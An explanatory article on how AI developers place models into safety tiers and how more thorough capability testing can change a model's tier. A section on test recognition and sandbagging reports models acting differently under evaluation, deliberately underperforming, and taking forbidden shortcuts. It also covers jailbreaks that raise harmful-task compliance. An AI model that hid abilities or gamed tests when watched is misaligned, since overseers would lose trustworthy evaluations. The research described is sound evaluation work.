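# Whether more sensitive capability evaluations should move AI models into stricter safety tiers

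## What are AI safety tiers, and how is a model placed in one?

An AI safety tier determines which safeguards a model needs. AI developers define these tiers in safety frameworks, documents that set out in advance what they will do if they find that a model can, for example, break into well-defended computer systems or help someone build a biological weapon. Each stricter tier begins at a capability threshold, a stated level of ability. A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards, such as tighter control over who may use it or better protection against theft. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its two tiers High and Critical.

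Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared developers' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that twelve developers had one by the end of 2025, and that nine of the twelve had defined capability thresholds. Most of these frameworks began as voluntary promises, but a California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now call for large developers to set their own thresholds or tiers.

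Developers sort models into tiers mainly by what the models can do rather than what they tend to do. A model that refuses every request to write an attack program may still be able to write one, and someone may find a way round the refusal or steal the model. So the developer runs a capability evaluation, a test of what the model can do. The weakness is that the result depends on the test. Testers who try harder may find an ability that an earlier test missed, and the model may then cross a threshold even though it hasn't changed.

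### From a threat scenario to a set of safeguards

OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is a good example of how a company places a model in a tier, because OpenAI has published both the rule and an application of it.

Defining safety tiers starts with a threat model, a description of how a particular harm could happen. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if there is a plausible path to such harm, evaluators can measure the ability behind it, people could not already do the same with the tools of about 2021, and the harm would be immediate or irreparable. Cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that speeds up its own improvement meet these criteria. The Critical level for cybersecurity is based on a scenario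 in which someone acting alone uses a model to find and exploit flaws in practically any software, and so breaks into military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI's own.

OpenAI derives the Critical threshold from the scenario. A model meets it if it can find previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many hardened, critical, real-world systems and turn them into working exploits without human help. It also meets it if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal by a person. The High level is easier to reach. A model qualifies if, for example, it automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. In general, OpenAI classes abilities as High if they make existing dangers significantly worse, and as Critical if they create an unprecedented danger. Neither definition contains a number, so someone has to judge how many systems count as "many"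 and how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened".

OpenAI cannot check this threshold by testing a model on real power grids, so it relies on proxy tests. Some are automated, and for each of these OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" beforehand, a score at which the model may have reached the real threshold. Others, which OpenAI calls deep dives, include attempts by human experts to push the model to its limits, laboratory studies, and assessments by outside organisations. These tests can measure something considerably different from the threshold. For example, ExploitBench, an automated test described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), measures whether a model can write exploits for known vulnerabilities. The threshold concerns unknown ones, so even a perfect score would not show that a model had reached it. To address this, OpenAI had experts test the model against a hardened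 browser and operating system.

The results then go to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deep dive. It weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests are, so a score alone does not move a model into another tier. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. If every automated test stays below its indicative threshold, the group may stop there, so a weak automated test can end the inquiry before an expert has looked at the model.

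The last step is to apply the safeguards that the tier requires. A High model needs safeguards before release and security controls during development. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, and in 2025 the company committed to halting further development until it had specified which safeguards would be sufficient. Safeguards against malicious users include refusals that withstand attempts to bypass them, monitoring of use, and restricting access to trusted people. Others, such as human and automated oversight and limits on what the model can access, guard against harmful actions that the model takes without being asked. Astra became the first model in the Critical tier when OpenAI designated it in September 2026.

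### What a test measures, and what "more sensitive" means

A test result describes a model together with a way of testing it. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance, by prompting, tools, more computing time or further training. Testers can get this wrong in quite simple ways. Anthropic (2026), in the public log of changes to its safety policy, acknowledges that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. (Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.)

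It helps to keep three quantities apart. A model's underlying capability is the most it could do if someone elicited it perfectly. Its measured capability is what a particular test, with its particular elicitation, gets it to do. Its accessible capability is what a realistic user or attacker could get it to do. If $S(e)$ is the model's score under an elicitation method $e$, then the underlying capability is

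$$C = \max_e S(e),$$

taken over all possible methods, and the elicitation gap is $C - S(e)$ for whichever method the testers used. Accessible capability, $A$, is the best score over only those methods that an attacker could manage. Now put the threshold at $T$. A model can cross it without changing if

$$S(e_1) < T \le S(e_2) \le C,$$

where $e_1$ is the old method and $e_2$ the new one. Nothing in this says on which side of $T$ the accessible capability $A$ lies. The developer's own staff may reach scores that no outsider could, and it can also happen that outsiders find a trick which the staff missed.

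OpenAI designs its tests to approximate what the attacker in its threat model could get the model to do. It uses the model's highest settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolding (software that gives the model tools and lets it work through a task in steps). If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), it suggests that testers also train the model further, since attackers could then do the same. Even so, OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do.

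All this assumes that the scores are accurate. If the test problems were in the training data, $S(e)$ overstates what the model can do. OpenAI had this worry about ExploitBench, so it built a second benchmark from recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Tests can therefore overstate a model's capabilities as well as understate them. Sensitivity is the chance that a test detects a dangerous capability the model has. Specificity is the chance that a test is negative for a model that lacks the capability. OpenAI's stated aim is "high precision and high recall". Recall is another word for sensitivity, but precision differs from specificity. Precision is the share of positive results that are correct, and it depends on both the quality of the test and how many of the tested models have the capability.

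When people call an evaluation "more sensitive", they may mean that it misses fewer real capabilities, which is the statistical sense, or that the testers put more effort into elicitation. The two often go together, but either can happen without the other. Suppose a developer sets its indicative threshold at 30 solved tasks out of 50, and a model solves 24 in a quick run. The testers then add better tools and allow ten attempts per task, and the model solves 33. The extra effort has probably made the test more sensitive in the statistical sense too. The developer could instead have left the test alone and lowered the threshold to 20. The test would then also miss fewer dangerous models, but it would flag more harmless ones. More effort doesn't always make a test better at detecting real capabilities. If the 50 tasks concern the wrong skill, more elicitation won't reveal the right one, and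 if the testers' hints give away part of the solution, the higher score reflects what the testers knew.

A negative result does not prove that a model is safe, because the test may have missed something. Ruling out a threshold means showing with enough confidence that a model is below it, and this has become harder as models have improved. In February 2026 Anthropic described ruling out its threshold for automated AI research as "increasingly difficult" and dependent on more subjective judgements than it would like. A developer that cannot rule out a threshold can make a precautionary designation, which places the model in the stricter tier without proof that it has crossed the threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" Critical abilities in Astra, a weaker claim than its September conclusion that Astra meets the threshold.

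### How the main frameworks arrange their tiers

OpenAI has the simplest layout, with two tiers, High and Critical, defined separately for each of its three tracked categories. It removed two lower levels in 2025 because they played no part in its decisions. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, but OpenAI still applied the 2025 definition of Critical to Astra two weeks later. It has since added further checks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes a safety review when a model moves from sandboxed research to employee use, and another when it moves to release.

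Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.0 of its framework, as quoted by METR, defines these as capability levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. To find them, the company identifies the main ways a model could cause such harm and the minimum set of abilities it would need to do so. It groups the levels under misuse, machine-learning research, and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend).

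Anthropic's numbered tiers, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), at first described both models and safeguards, but from October 2024 they described only safeguards. A rewrite in February 2026 shifted the emphasis from numbered levels to thresholds. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, still uses "ASL-3" as the name for protections that current models already have. Anthropic no longer lists in advance the controls that more capable future models will require, an approach it found "overly rigid". The policy instead focuses on what argument a developer should be able to make that the risk is low. For each threshold, it gives Anthropic's own plans and a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own.

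Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for novel types. Anthropic calls these CB-1 and CB-2 elsewhere, but not in the policy. The third concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the fourth concerns automated research and development. None covers cyberattacks, so Anthropic has no tier corresponding to OpenAI's Critical tier for cybersecurity.

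Even where the frameworks overlap, they do not draw the line in the same place. Much depends on uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already have. The thresholds for help with biological weapons differ in whom they assume the model is helping and in what they compare it with:

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with | What the model must make possible |
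|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | No stated baseline | Making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 (quoted by METR) | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |

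One and the same laboratory study could therefore put a model over one company's line and leave it under another's.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is only partly about any single model, so a better test of one model can inform the decision about whether it has been met but cannot settle it. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. On 10 November 2026, the company stated in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that quotes the filing, Anthropic based this on the models it expects and on its overall rate of progress, and explicitly not on observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic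 had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, while calling that assessment uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had passed its early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

### Why a model's tier can change

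A reclassification is a change in a model's assigned tier. It might happen for any of four reasons, which call for different responses.

The model may have changed. Further training can add abilities, and OpenAI reassesses even small updates if they bring an unexpectedly large gain.

A model can move to a different tier because the threshold has changed. In 2024 Anthropic decided that a certain level of ability to operate and replicate autonomously would trigger more testing rather than stricter safeguards, because it no longer believed that this level of ability called for those safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists two more revisions made since the previous report, to the thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons.

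The model's surroundings may have changed. A model that could only answer questions may gain access to tools, its developer may release the weights, or attackers may become more skilled. These changes can raise the model's accessible capability while its underlying capability stays the same. OpenAI reopens its assessment of a model when a significant change in how it offers the model makes that assessment out of date.

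Or the test may have changed while the model, the threshold and the surroundings stayed the same. The dispute over more sensitive evaluations is about this case, which can sometimes be hard to distinguish from a change in surroundings. If someone publishes a better scaffold, both testers and attackers can use it, so measured and accessible capability rise together. If the developer builds the scaffold and keeps it private, only measured capability rises at first.

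Developers often introduce new tests along with a new model, so outsiders may not know whether a change of tier came from a more capable model or a more sensitive test. Running the old model on the new test helps to separate these causes. OpenAI ran both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had placed in the High tier, on the new set of recent vulnerabilities, and reports that Astra did much better. Because both models took the same test, the difference in their scores is evidence that Astra is more capable. If Sol had scored as well as Astra, OpenAI would have had to consider whether Sol also belonged in the Critical tier.

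## How much can more thorough testing change the result for the same model?

OpenAI gave Astra and Sol the same test to see how the two models differed. To find out how much a result depends on the testers, researchers instead keep the model fixed and change how they test it.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early estimate in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*. They reviewed published techniques for improving a finished model, such as better prompts, tools, and choosing the best of several answers. For each technique, they estimated how much more computing power a developer would have had to use in training to get the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to more than five times as much training computation, and some to more than twenty times. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on chosen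 material, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Because the estimate relies on ordinary benchmarks and no new experiments, it shows that inexpensive techniques can change scores substantially, but not how much they change results on dangerous tasks.

### Prompts, repeated attempts, tools and hints

A better prompt can raise a score just by making the task clearer, or by getting the model to plan and check its work. Repeated attempts work differently, because they exploit luck. If a model solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

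$$1-(1-p_i)^k.$$

A model that solves a task one time in ten has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. More attempts don't help if the model can never solve the task, or if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded. Recognising success is easy in hacking, where an exploit either works or doesn't, and much harder for a laboratory protocol that nobody has carried out.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker could gain from methods like these in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. They used capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to break a small system or puzzle to find a hidden string. The attacker had eight hours of computing time on an H100, a data-centre graphics chip, and could run more attempts, let each attempt go on for longer, have the model refine its own prompt, train it on its own successes, or reorganise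 the steps of its work. This small budget was enough to improve results by more than 40% relative to the baseline, without any outside help. (For example, a relative gain of 40% would raise a success rate of 50% to 70%.) The exercises come from a contest for school pupils, so the result is better evidence of how little computing the improvement took than of what the model could do to a real company.

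Tools help because the model can act, see what happened and correct itself. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, on 300 faults from real software projects. When the model received the relevant files and had to write a repair in a single attempt, it fixed 2.7% of the faults. With a plain command line, where it could run programs and read the error messages, it fixed 11%. With commands designed for a language model, which made it easier to search files and warned it about faulty edits, it fixed 18%. Better agent software (the "scaffold" of the previous section) therefore raised the score nearly sevenfold, although the model still failed to fix most of the faults.

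Expert guidance has a less certain effect. *Cybench* (2024), by Zhang, Perry and colleagues, contains 40 capture-the-flag tasks from professional-level competitions. Testers can set a task whole or break it into smaller questions that lead towards the answer. With the smaller questions, GPT-4o's score rose from five tasks to seven, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from seven to six. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and a fixed list of questions is a weak substitute for an expert who watches the model work and steps in when it goes wrong.

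### Larger token budgets

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A token budget limits how long a model may work on a task. When the budget runs out, the testers record a failure, even if the model was still making progress.

The most systematic study of this is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, using the same plain scaffold throughout and token budgets ten to a thousand times the usual level. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions across many subjects, the models could use 5 million tokens per attempt, compared with the 64,000 that published tests typically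 allow. To let the models make use of the larger budgets, the scaffold replaced the earlier part of a model's working record with a summary written by the model when the record grew too long. It also let the model submit up to 999 answers to each task. The model was told whether each answer was correct in only one of the experiment's two versions.

Larger budgets substantially improved results on Humanity's Last Exam, expert-level mathematics, command-line tasks and two cybersecurity tests that AISI had run earlier under a similar protocol. The gains were smaller elsewhere. Allowing resubmissions helped on every benchmark in the main experiment. Splitting the budget among many short attempts worked best for question-and-answer tasks and worst for tasks where the model changes its environment as it works. Attacking a network involves such changes, so a tester who replaces one long run with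 several short ones may not get the full benefit of the budget.

McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually made better use of a large budget, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. Keeping the budget constant across models makes their scores comparable, but a budget that was adequate for an old model may understate a new model's ability by a wider margin. They recommend reporting results as a curve over a wide range of budgets. If the curve is still rising at the end, the test has not reached the model's limit. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because a limit on the number of steps or poor handling of a long record can also stop a model from improving.

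AISI tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks on cyber ranges, which it describes as simulated networks, built by experts, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed about 22 steps on average with 100 million tokens, and their progress had not levelled off. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten runs, and Mythos Preview in three.

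Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that, in a later round of tests, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs, up from three. McFadyen and colleagues explain that Anthropic had supplied a newer version of the model under the same name, so the increase does not measure the effect of better elicitation. GPT-5.5 went from two completions to three, a difference well within chance for ten runs.

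AISI's hardest range so far gives a better idea of what the testing budget can achieve. The target in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, is a simulated company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all 11 that it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI compared models rather than levels of effort, but the successful runs still show how much effort success took. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* puts the fastest run at about $50, or roughly 22 million tokens at the same price per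 token.

AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on some of its shorter cyber tasks. Under that limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have failed all 12 of its Zero Energy runs and scored zero instead of 100%.

The same amount of testing could also have produced a lower result. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a network configuration fault gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, which AISI plans to correct. AISI also said that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could improve the results. A score of 12 out of 12 can't go any higher, so on this range the improvement would show up only as faster or cheaper attacks.

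### Removing refusals and training the model further

Most tests count a refusal as a failure, so the score reflects both the model's ability and its tendency to refuse. Testers can separate the two by turning off the developer's safeguards, as AISI did for Zero Energy. They can also use a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the refusal, or train a version of the model that rarely refuses.

*AgentHarm* (2024), by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, gives an idea of how large the effect can be. The benchmark tests whether models will carry out harmful multi-step tasks with simulated tools. GPT-4o refused 48.9% of the requests and scored 48.4%. With a simple jailbreak template, it refused 13.6% and scored 72.7%. The score rose because the model tried more of the tasks, not because it had become better at them. Testing a version that doesn't refuse largely removes this source of error, so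 a developer who already does this can't expect another gain of the same size.

Fine-tuning goes further, because it changes the model's weights. Testers can train the model on examples of good solutions, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This can bring out an ability the model already had but seldom used, and with enough training it can also teach a new one. That makes it unclear whether testers have elicited a capability or added one, though this hardly matters for a model with public weights, because attackers can train it too.

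OpenAI tested this before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. To make the model as dangerous as a well-equipped attacker could, they first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and another on capture-the-flag cybersecurity exercises.

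Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than o3, an OpenAI model already placed below High in both areas. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High either, and released it. The High threshold has no number attached to it, and the comparison with o3 made it possible to place gpt-oss below the threshold without saying exactly where it is. But the conclusion depends on the earlier judgement about o3, and OpenAI was assessing a model it wanted to release. The experiment is still the best example of very strong elicitation that left the tier unchanged. A developer with weaker training methods would have had less reason for confidence, since a failure to reach High might have been due to the training.

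### Models that recognise tests or underperform in them

All these methods assume that the model is trying to do well. But it may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or it may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Most evidence on test recognition comes from tests of behaviour, not capability.

In early December 2026, several outlets reported that OpenAI's models increasingly notice when they are being tested. The reports drew on OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, which explains that more capable models are better at spotting artificial data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem deliberately placed. A test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may therefore look artificial to the next.

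OpenAI based part of this on an experiment in Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), which compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six respected them less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57% to 84% of the test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of the real ones.

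Recognising the test alone doesn't seem to have caused the difference. When Hsu and Arnesen told a model it was being evaluated, its performance did not change significantly. When they told it what the evaluation was for, performance rose if the stated purpose was correct and fell if it was wrong. Runs without this added information showed a similar pattern. Models that correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data. A model can therefore perform poorly because it misunderstands what the testers want, without trying to deceive them. The test cases only approximately matched the real cases, and six models are a small sample.

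A small experiment on an Anthropic model had a different result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%. The line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The two experiments may be compatible, because the added line also hints at what the benchmark measures. The work took only a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative.

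Neither study shows a model hiding a dangerous ability, but Anthropic considers this possible in its 2026 risk report, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. In the company's view, a model might underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities because a person told it to, or because it chose to, for example to improve its chances of release or to face less monitoring.

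In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied whether testers could recover a model's hidden ability. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers could see what a model was able to do with the password, then measure how much of that ability each elicitation method recovered without it. This is impossible with an ordinary model because nobody knows its underlying capability.

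Fine-tuning on a few high-quality examples was often enough to recover the full ability, and training on one kind of task sometimes unlocked others, even those behind a different password. Reinforcement learning often worked when the researchers could score answers but had no good examples. It was less reliable, though, and good examples may be missing for the most worrying abilities, because nobody can write a demonstration if the model can do something that no human expert can.

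Later work has mostly confirmed that training is the strongest method. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at AISI and elsewhere had one team prepare five models, some of which underperformed on purpose. A second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Studying the answers failed when a model imitated a weaker one well. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the underperforming models' full performance. It sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming. This ambiguity matters less for choosing a safety tier, because the tier depends on what the model can do and not on why it scored badly at first.

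More thorough testing may also not help, for a theoretical reason. If a strong model gives exactly the same reply as a weaker one to every input the testers try, their records for the two models will be identical, and so must any verdict based on those records. Mahran (2026) develops this idea into a general theory of testing in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. According to Mahran, an evaluator who can tell more replies apart may catch an imperfect imitation, but no test of behaviour can expose a perfect one. More attempts, larger budgets and better prompts do not help if the imitation continues under all of them.

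The theorem is consistent with the success of fine-tuning, because Mahran treats a fine-tuned model, whose weights have changed, as a different agent that may no longer imitate the weaker one. The theorem doesn't show that real models can imitate a weaker model perfectly across thousands of varied tasks. If a model's score stays level as testers add tokens and attempts, the model may have reached its limit, or it may be holding back. Testers have better reason to think it has reached its limit if they have also trained it on the task.

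### How near the threshold must a model be?

The example in the previous section had an indicative threshold of 30 tasks out of 50. If a more thorough test multiplies the score by $g$, a model reaches the threshold only if its first score was at least $30/g$. The table below applies the gains from the experiments above to that example.

| What the testers changed | Result before | Result after | First score needed to reach 30 of 50 |
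|---|---|---|---|
| Command line instead of a single written answer (GPT-4 Turbo) | 2.7% | 11% | 8 |
| Special commands instead of a plain command line (GPT-4 Turbo) | 11% | 18% | 19 |
| Jailbreak template (GPT-4o) | 48.4% | 72.7% | 20 |
| Task broken into smaller questions (GPT-4o) | 12.5% | 17.5% | 22 |
| Eight hours of cheap improvements (Wei and colleagues) | Baseline | Over 40% better | 22 or fewer |

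These figures are rough because a ratio measured on one test need not hold on another, and gains must shrink as a score approaches 100%. Even so, the quality of the first test seems to matter as much as the model's distance from the threshold. If the first test was crude, even a model that solved 8 tasks might cross the threshold. If the testers had already removed refusals and used decent tools, a model would need to start at around 20. A developer whose model scored 10 on that better test could be fairly confident that moderate extra work would not change the tier.

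For token budgets, it is more natural to look at the slope, meaning how many more tasks a model solves each time the budget grows tenfold. Suppose a model solves 24 tasks, needs six more to reach the threshold, and gains five per tenfold increase. It would reach the threshold with a budget about 16 times as large ($10^{6/5} \approx 16$), well within the range that McFadyen and colleagues tested. If it gained only one task per tenfold increase, it would need a budget a million times as large, which is beyond any plausible effort of this kind. Real curves are not always straight, so a projection far beyond the tested range is little more than a guess.

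The first score can also hide how close a model is. Suppose two models each solve 24 of the 50 tasks in a single attempt. One only ever solves the same 24, so it still has 24 after ten attempts. The other has a 48% chance on every task, so after ten attempts it will have solved all or almost all 50. Testers can tell them apart only if they run each task several times and look at the results task by task.

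A score of zero is the hardest to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have scored zero on Zero Energy with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, yet it needed only more time to succeed in every run. Partial progress is a better guide in such cases, and testers can measure it on a range like The Last Ones by counting the steps completed. A model that completes 22 of 32 steps and is still advancing when its tokens run out is much closer to success than one that stops at the fifth step however long it works.

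## Does a higher test result mean that the risk has risen?

A larger token budget or a better scaffold can raise a score a long way, but attackers gain nothing from a test that a developer runs in private. It is easier to see when the danger grows along with the score if measured and accessible capability are both written as subtractions from the same number. Let $c$ be the model's underlying capability, $g_t$ the tester's elicitation gap, and $g_u$ the corresponding gap for a realistic user or attacker. Measured capability $m$ and accessible capability $a$ are then

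$$m = c - g_t, \qquad a = c - g_u.$$

A better test makes $g_t$ smaller, so $m$ rises while $c$ and $a$ stay the same. The danger may be unchanged even though the developer's estimate of it has changed. Conversely, if attackers get better tools, $g_u$ shrinks and $a$ rises, but the developer's score stays the same until somebody repeats the test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) similarly argues that improved scaffolding can call for new safeguards even if the model's capabilities remain constant.

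Nobody can observe $c$ directly. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). This would avoid much of the elicitation problem, because testers wouldn't have to coax a good performance out of the model. But according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), Pachocki concedes that perplexity does not map directly onto tasks, and that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. Perplexity therefore can't show how close a model is to a threshold for cyberattacks, and developers still have to infer $c$ from $m$.

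### A worked example

Suppose a developer measures hacking ability on a scale from 0 to 100 and sets the threshold for its stricter tier at 60. The model's underlying capability is 70, but the developer cannot know this. An old test gives 52 and a new one gives 64. A realistic attacker can get the model to perform at 55 today, and at 62 once better tools have spread.

| Moment | Measured capability | Accessible capability | Underlying capability |
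|---|---|---|---|
| After the old test | 52 | 55 | 70 |
| After the new test | 64 | 55 | 70 |
| Once better tools have spread | 64 | 62 | 70 |

After the old test, the developer puts the model in the lower tier. If the tier should depend on the most the model could do, that decision was already wrong, because 70 is above the threshold. If it should depend on what attackers can do now, the decision was right, but partly by luck, because attackers could already get more out of the model than the testers had. The old test had a gap of 18 points, while the attackers' gap was 15.

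The new test raises the score to 64, while attackers still reach only 55. This puts nobody in more danger, but there is still a case for the stricter tier. If the score is accurate, the developer now knows that $c$ is at least 64, so attackers who find the same methods will cross the threshold. Safeguards also take time to build, and OpenAI commits to starting work on them once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before formally deciding that it has. The strength of this case depends on how soon attackers are likely to catch up. If the testers' advantage came from a method that will be in public software within months, waiting gains very little. But the lower tier may still be adequate against misuse if the advantage came from resources that no attacker will have during the model's lifetime.

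Once better tools have spread, attackers reach 62. The risk has now risen, and the model belongs in the stricter tier whether the threshold refers to underlying or accessible capability. But the developer's score is still 64, so a developer that watches only its own scores gets a warning when it adopts the new test and no further signal when the risk rises. If it had kept the old test, its score would still be 52.

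### Should the tier stand, rise or wait for a new threshold?

When a more sensitive evaluation gives a higher result for the same model, the model has not become more dangerous. But that is a poor reason to keep it in its old tier, because the tier rested on an estimate that the developer now has reason to think was too low. Similarly, an engineer who finds a crack in a bridge doesn't keep the old weight limit just because the crack was there at the last inspection.

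OpenAI's framework contains a limited version of this position. If the company has found a model to be below High, it ordinarily requires no extra safeguards for models that it fine-tunes or distils from that model, unless it has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. (Distilling means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one.) This is a reasonable way to decide which models to re-examine, but it does not require the company to disregard a higher result that it already has.

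The opposite view is that the tier should follow the best current estimate, whatever caused the estimate to change. OpenAI's handling of Astra fits this view. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company based its August statement that it could not rule out the Critical level on internal evaluations from the previous few days and on expert assessments. By September it had gathered more evidence and run additional evaluations, and OpenAI then concluded that Astra met the threshold "with the right tools and access". That qualification makes it a statement about potential, since not every user has the right tools and access. (It isn't a pure case of a better test changing the tier, because Astra was a new model and OpenAI was still working on it.)

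*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models for dangerous capabilities, also distinguishes potential from actual harm. It defines a dangerous capability by how far the model can help an attacker progress along a path to misuse. The resulting harm also depends on the user's intent, the setting, and any filters on the model's output.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, think it would be better in principle to assign tiers directly by risk. They define risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, and a risk threshold as a limit on the risk that a company or regulator will accept. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to assign tiers this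 way, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help set them. On this view, capability is a stand-in for risk, and a developer that moves a model up a tier after a better test is using the stand-in as intended. The developer should still expect that capability and risk sometimes won't match, as in the middle row of the table.

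A more technical objection is that the developer set the threshold with the old test in mind, so it can't simply compare the new test's score with that threshold. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluation, lends this some support. It describes benchmark results as snapshots and cites METR's finding that, on certain tasks, changing the elicitation makes much more difference than changing the model version.

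The example shows what recalibration would involve. Suppose the developer chose 60 by looking at the models it had already tested, and decided that any model scoring 60 on the old test would need stronger safeguards. Because the old test has a gap of 18, this line corresponds to an underlying capability of 78. The new test has a gap of 6, so the same line falls at 72, and a score of 64 is still below it. But perhaps the developer meant 60 as a limit on underlying capability. In that case it should have drawn the line on the old test at 42, and the model was already over it when it scored 52. So the correction either leaves the model in the lower tier or shows that it should never have been there, depending on what the developer meant by 60. (Both calculations assume that each test has the same gap for every model. Newer models usually make better use of large budgets, so this is unlikely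 to hold exactly.)

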